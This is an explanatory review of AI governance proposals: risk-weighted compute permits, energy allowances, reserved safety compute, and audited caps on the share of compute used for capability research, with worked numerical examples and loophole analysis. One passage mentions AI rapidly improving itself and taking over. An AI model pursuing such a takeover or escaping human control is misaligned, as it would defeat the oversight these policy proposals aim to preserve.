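In his proposal, a regulator first decides which training runs are "high-stakes", using compute thresholds and other signs of capability. It caps the total compute for those runs in each period, and developers obtain tradable permits. Independent evaluators assess each developer's safeguards and the danger of misuse. Their findings determine a multiplier, so a developer with strong safeguards needs fewer permits for the same compute than one with weak safeguards. Random audits and rising penalties are meant to make compliance cheaper than evasion, without anyone watching every run as it happens.

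If the government auctions the permits, the revenue could pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them. Christoph also suggests that groups of countries recognise one another's audits, so that developers don't have to repeat the same checks.

In the risk example, 80 units of covered training with a weight of 1 and 20 units of uncovered training with a weight of 2 use a total of 120 permits. Safer practice then cuts the weight on covered training to 0.6, so the same covered training needs 48 permits instead of 80. This frees 32 permits, enough for about 53 more units of covered training or 16 more of uncovered training.

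| Use of the 32 freed permits | Covered training | Uncovered training | Total compute | Weighted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More covered training | 133 | 20 | 153 | 120 |
| More uncovered training | 80 | 36 | 116 | 120 |
| The government retires them | 80 | 20 | 100 | 88 |

The cap now fixes weighted risk instead of compute. If the weights are right, displacement can't raise total risk above 120, whereas under an ordinary cap it reached 130 when 30 units moved. But total risk doesn't fall either, because developers turn every gain in safety into more compute unless the government tightens the cap or developers run out of chips.

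Weighting also makes it harder for uncovered developers to outbid covered ones. A unit of uncovered training takes 2 permits and a unit of covered training takes 0.6, so an uncovered developer would have to value compute more than 3.3 times as highly as a covered developer to win the freed permits. Under an ordinary cap, it would only have to value compute slightly more.

Retiring the 32 permits doesn't have to remove the reward for safety. If developers buy permits at auction, a developer that lowers its weight needs 32 fewer and saves the money it would have spent on them, even if the government also sells 32 fewer in total. But if the government gives developers permits for free and takes back any they no longer need, they gain nothing by becoming safer.

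Risk weights don't limit the danger of any one run. A rich developer could skip a precaution and buy more permits instead, so some precautions would still have to be compulsory.

#### When the weights are wrong

Suppose the true risk of uncovered training is 3 per unit, but evaluators give it a weight of 2. The true total risk starts at 140, although developers hold only 120 permits. When covered training becomes safer and uncovered developers use the freed permits for 16 more units, the true total risk rises to 156. Developers still use 120 permits, so the regulator sees no change.

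Giving developers too much credit for safety causes a similar problem. If safer practice lowers the risk per unit of covered training to 0.8, but evaluators set the weight at 0.6, the 53 extra units of covered training raise the true total risk from 120 to about 147.

An error in the weights does less harm if it affects them all equally. If all training is twice as dangerous as the evaluators think, riskier training still has a higher weight, and the regulator can make up for the error by halving the cap. Errors that differ between developers are worse because more permits go to the training whose danger evaluators have underestimated. These errors are also unlikely to cancel out, because developers have a reason to choose projects whose weights are too low, especially if they know more about the dangers than the evaluators do.

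Christoph compares risk-weighted permits with bank regulation, under which a bank must hold more capital against a risky asset than a safe one. Bank regulators also have to deal with rough measurements and attempts to exploit them, and he argues that imperfect pricing still works better than none. But AI regulators have no record of catastrophes comparable to bank regulators' long records of unpaid loans, so the multipliers would have to rest on the kind of quantitative risk estimate that Koessler and colleagues consider unreliable.

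Weights could also become political. Writing about risk assessments in general, AI Futures Project warns that companies would press assessors for favourable results and that a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. A fixed limit on compute leaves less room for such judgments.

The boundary of the high-stakes category is another weak point, because training outside it needs no permits. Christoph warns that developers could split work into runs below the threshold, and that governments might use the monitoring system to spy on private research. He says carbon markets took years to calibrate. The EU issued too many permits at first and prices crashed, but it later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47%.

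### A compute market that rewards efficiency

Bornstein and Bedi's *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) has a similar name but very different aims, which are to save energy and help smaller companies compete with large ones. They would limit the electricity used for inference and leave training uncapped, because they think a cap on all computation would harm research.

Each company would receive free allowances according to the formula

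allowances = computation × benchmark energy per operation × adjustment factor.

Suppose a company does 100 units of computation, the benchmark is 1 unit of energy per unit of computation, and the adjustment factor is 1, so the company receives 100 allowances. If its chips and software need only 0.8 units of energy per unit of computation, it can sell 20 allowances or increase its computation to 125 units. As with risk-weighted permits, a company can respond to an improvement by using more compute.

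Bornstein and Bedi make the allowances free because they expect companies to move abroad if they have to buy them, which they call "AI leakage". The adjustment factor lets the regulator give more allowances to companies that use clean energy and fewer to those that have broken the rules.

Their mathematical model has one company choosing how much computation *x* to do. More computation reduces its models' errors, which cost it 1/*x*^*k*, where *k* describes how quickly errors fall. Each unit of computation costs *a*, and an allowance for it has a market price of *b*. The company's best choice is

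*x* = (*k* / (*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k* + 1)).

If *k* and *a* are both 1, the company does 1 unit of computation without the scheme and half a unit when allowances cost 3. It cuts back even if it received its allowances for free, because using an allowance means giving up the money it could get by selling it.

The model can't show whether there is a waterbed effect, because it takes the allowance price as given and doesn't require the allowances some companies sell to equal those that others buy. The total number of allowances isn't firmly fixed either. A company that does more computation receives more allowances later, so the total can grow unless the regulator tightens the benchmark fast enough to prevent it.

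The scheme also does not account for risk, since an allowance covers the same amount of energy whether the model translates letters or searches for software flaws. And because the scheme does not limit training, a company that cuts inference to save allowances could use the idle chips to train a new model. A government concerned about dangerous training would want to discourage that shift.

Bornstein and Bedi also briefly mention a deposit scheme that does address safety. A developer would pay a deposit for each model and get it back with interest if the model had caused no safety problems after a set time. The scheme doesn't cap total compute, so a developer that decided not to train a model wouldn't free up permits for others.

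### Reserving compute for customers and safety research

A government could decide how companies use freed compute instead of withdrawing it. The AI Futures Project, for example, suggests requiring companies to devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research. A company with 100,000 chips could then use at most 5,000 for capability research.

Limits on capability research, such as a cap of 5,000 chips, stop a company from moving a large amount of compute from a model covered by the safety standards into experiments, because experiments also count as capability research. However, the company can still switch from a covered model to an uncovered one within the cap.

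Safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research because many projects serve both purposes. AI Futures Project would avoid most disputes over classification by making companies publish the code and results of everything they run on the reserved safety compute. A company that used it for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. Auditors could allow exceptions, for example for code that reveals a model's design.

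Publishing safety research may make it less useful if companies keep their best models and methods out of it to protect them. AI Futures Project suggests starting with a minimum of about 5% of compute for safety research, which would do little harm even if all of it ended up helping capability, and raising the minimum to 25% once the rules work. Even then, it assumes that the published safety research would advance capability as much as giving capability research another 5% of compute.

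Companies could also get around a customer minimum by buying training data that an outside firm generated with their own model. AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customers' data.

In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose that the government identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. Incentives would steer a company's compute and staff towards serving customers, building new applications, safety research or protecting society against misuse only if the company crossed a threshold. They think AI could still improve much faster under this system than it does today.

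### A cap on the share used for capability research

Larsen and Dean propose combining a share cap with verified compute allocation disclosures, which are public reports of how each company uses its compute.

| Use of compute | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including work for customers that later feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Other work for customers | 19% | 51% |
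| Systems that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capability | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

To produce the report, the company would log every job with its owner, chip type and hours used. It would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, and AI systems and people would together sort the jobs into categories. Work that helps both safety and capability would count as capability research.

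Larsen and Dean suggest a report every two weeks, checked by an outside auditor. Each report would estimate its own error and describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company didn't count as capability research. The reports could begin as part of the safety framework that California already requires, and later move into financial statements or another form that carries real legal liability.

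They estimate that a 15% cap on capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They call the estimate rough and say a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over. The delay would give governments time to set up something more lasting, such as Plan A.

#### Why a share cap loosens over time

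A share cap limits the fraction of a company's compute that can go to capability research, so the amount it allows grows with the company's total compute. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 64,000 for capability research. A 15% cap cuts that to 15,000. If the company's compute doubles every six months, it has the equivalent of 400,000 chips after a year and may use 60,000 of them for capability research, almost as many as before the cap. Without the cap, it would have used 256,000.

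*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) also uses six-month doubling, based on one year of Anthropic's spending, and calls it a fast case. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) adds that a company might invest more because of the cap, to regain its old speed. Under a 15% cap, each additional chip for capability research requires between five and six more for other uses. A company whose customers will pay for those other chips may find this worthwhile.

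In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof suggests a hard cap on the total compute used for internal research, with a progressive tax on amounts below it. If each company had its own absolute limit and couldn't sell the unused part, one company's restraint wouldn't raise another's limit. But that restraint could still free scarce chips for a company that hadn't reached its limit.

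#### Which companies and which compute the cap covers

Larsen and Dean consider applying the rule only to frontier companies. Its effect on displacement would then depend on who buys the compute those companies stop using for research. In the example above, the cap moves 49,000 chips from capability research to other uses, including serving customers. One of those customers could be an exempt developer that rents 10,000 chips' worth of inference to generate training data. The seller would report this as serving customers and stay within its cap, but the compute would still go to capability research.

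To prevent displacement, the government could apply the cap to every developer that does a large amount of capability research, or require sellers to find out what their largest customers are doing. The proposed logs would identify the account that placed an order and the model it used, but would not contain the text of conversations the seller had promised the customer not to keep.

A capped company might also use outside compute, by hiring a contractor to run experiments in another data centre or using a competitor's model for its own research. Larsen and Dean regard outside compute and misclassified research as two of the most worrying loopholes, partly because a company could do either without deliberately lying. They would require companies to declare explicitly that they do neither.

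#### What auditors need to verify

An auditor has to establish how many chips a company controls and what those chips are used for. Eli Lifland of AI Futures Project argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that almost every plan to slow AI needs both checks. Enforcing even a rule that only requires safeguards means stopping companies without them from training, which is impossible if they have unmonitored chips.

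Larsen and Dean don't think their basic system of logs and audits could withstand a determined attempt to cheat. They believe stronger measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reports using 15% for capability research, the most the cap allows, might be using 21%, which is 40% over the cap.

Lifland also explains why a rule should restrict research as well as training runs. If a standard only delays large runs, researchers can keep using compute to find better methods, and the unused improvements accumulate. Capability may then jump when the next run begins, and competitors or foreign governments may copy or steal the improvements in the meantime. Under a cap on total compute, the delay would increase these risks by freeing compute for that research.

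### Who should give up compute for safety research

Safety research also needs compute, and a rule that moves freed compute to safety research keeps it from other developers. In the paper on allocation, Gan asks whether the compute for safety research should come from the share that serves customers or the share used for capability research. Gan models one company that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety research. As in Gan's model of a leader and a follower, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

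Taking compute from customers reduces their service without delaying new models, while taking it from capability research does delay them. The delay gives safety researchers more time, but it also exposes the world to each successive dangerous model for longer and makes customers wait longer for better models.

Where compute should come from depends on how much customers could use once development finishes and capability research no longer needs its chips. If they could use more than 63.5% of all compute, they benefit from development finishing quickly, so it is better to take compute from them than from capability research. Otherwise, they lose little by waiting, so capability research should give up compute too.

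Suppose a regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise receive during the 18 months. Taking all the extra safety compute from customers, with more taken early on, lowers a 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. Allowing cuts to capability research as well improves these results by less than one percentage point.

The answer could change with capability research's share of compute and with the allowance for lost services. In Gan's model, taking compute from capability research causes a smaller loss than taking it from customer services once capability research uses more than 64% of compute. Gan cites a company whose accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes some internal work besides capability research, but it suggests that the 50% share in the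 main example may be too low. A larger allowance for lost services also favours taking compute from capability research, because each further cut to services hurts customers more.

Displacement, which a model of a single company leaves out, is another reason to take compute from capability research. If the safety share stays constant, the 11.5% allowance would reduce customers' share of compute from 45% to about 35%. Some customers would probably switch to an uncovered developer, which would then need more compute to serve them.

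### Fixed shares or a ceiling on risk

Gan's paper on risk ceilings compares a limit on monthly risk, such as the 1% that AI Futures Project suggests, with fixed shares of compute. In Gan's version of the limit, a company that has to slow down puts the freed compute into safety research, so other developers don't receive it. How long development takes under the limit depends on how much safety research achieves. Fixed shares determine how fast AI develops, but the resulting risk depends on the same unknown.

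Gan tests fixed minimum shares that leave 7.7% of compute for capability research. Development then takes 30 months instead of 18. If safety research achieves nothing, the minimums raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Moving to a stronger model is as dangerous as before, but the company spends more months at each level of capability, and each month with a dangerous model adds to the risk.

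This is an extreme assumption. In all ten of Gan's versions of how safety research might work, the minimums lower the chance of catastrophe, by 15 to 71 percentage points. The ceiling raises it by as much as 24 points in some versions and lowers it by as much as 74 in others. Most of the delay from the ceiling comes late, so it works poorly if safety research makes little progress at that stage.

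A strict ceiling can also require more delay than a government will accept. Without further safety research, the final model in the main example would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Reducing the danger that much takes at least 17.2 months, even if the company uses all its compute for safety research. Gan assumes a rival needs 12 months to catch up and allows no more delay than that. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, no rule could meet both limits.

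If it were at least 69% as productive, the company could keep both by spending a year entirely on safety research and then developing its models at the usual speed. Its compute would have quadrupled by then, so development would need only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest could still go to safety. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 8%. However, customers would get no service until development finished after 30 months. They would lose 13% of the value of the company's services over five years, which would give them a strong reason to move to a developer outside the rule.
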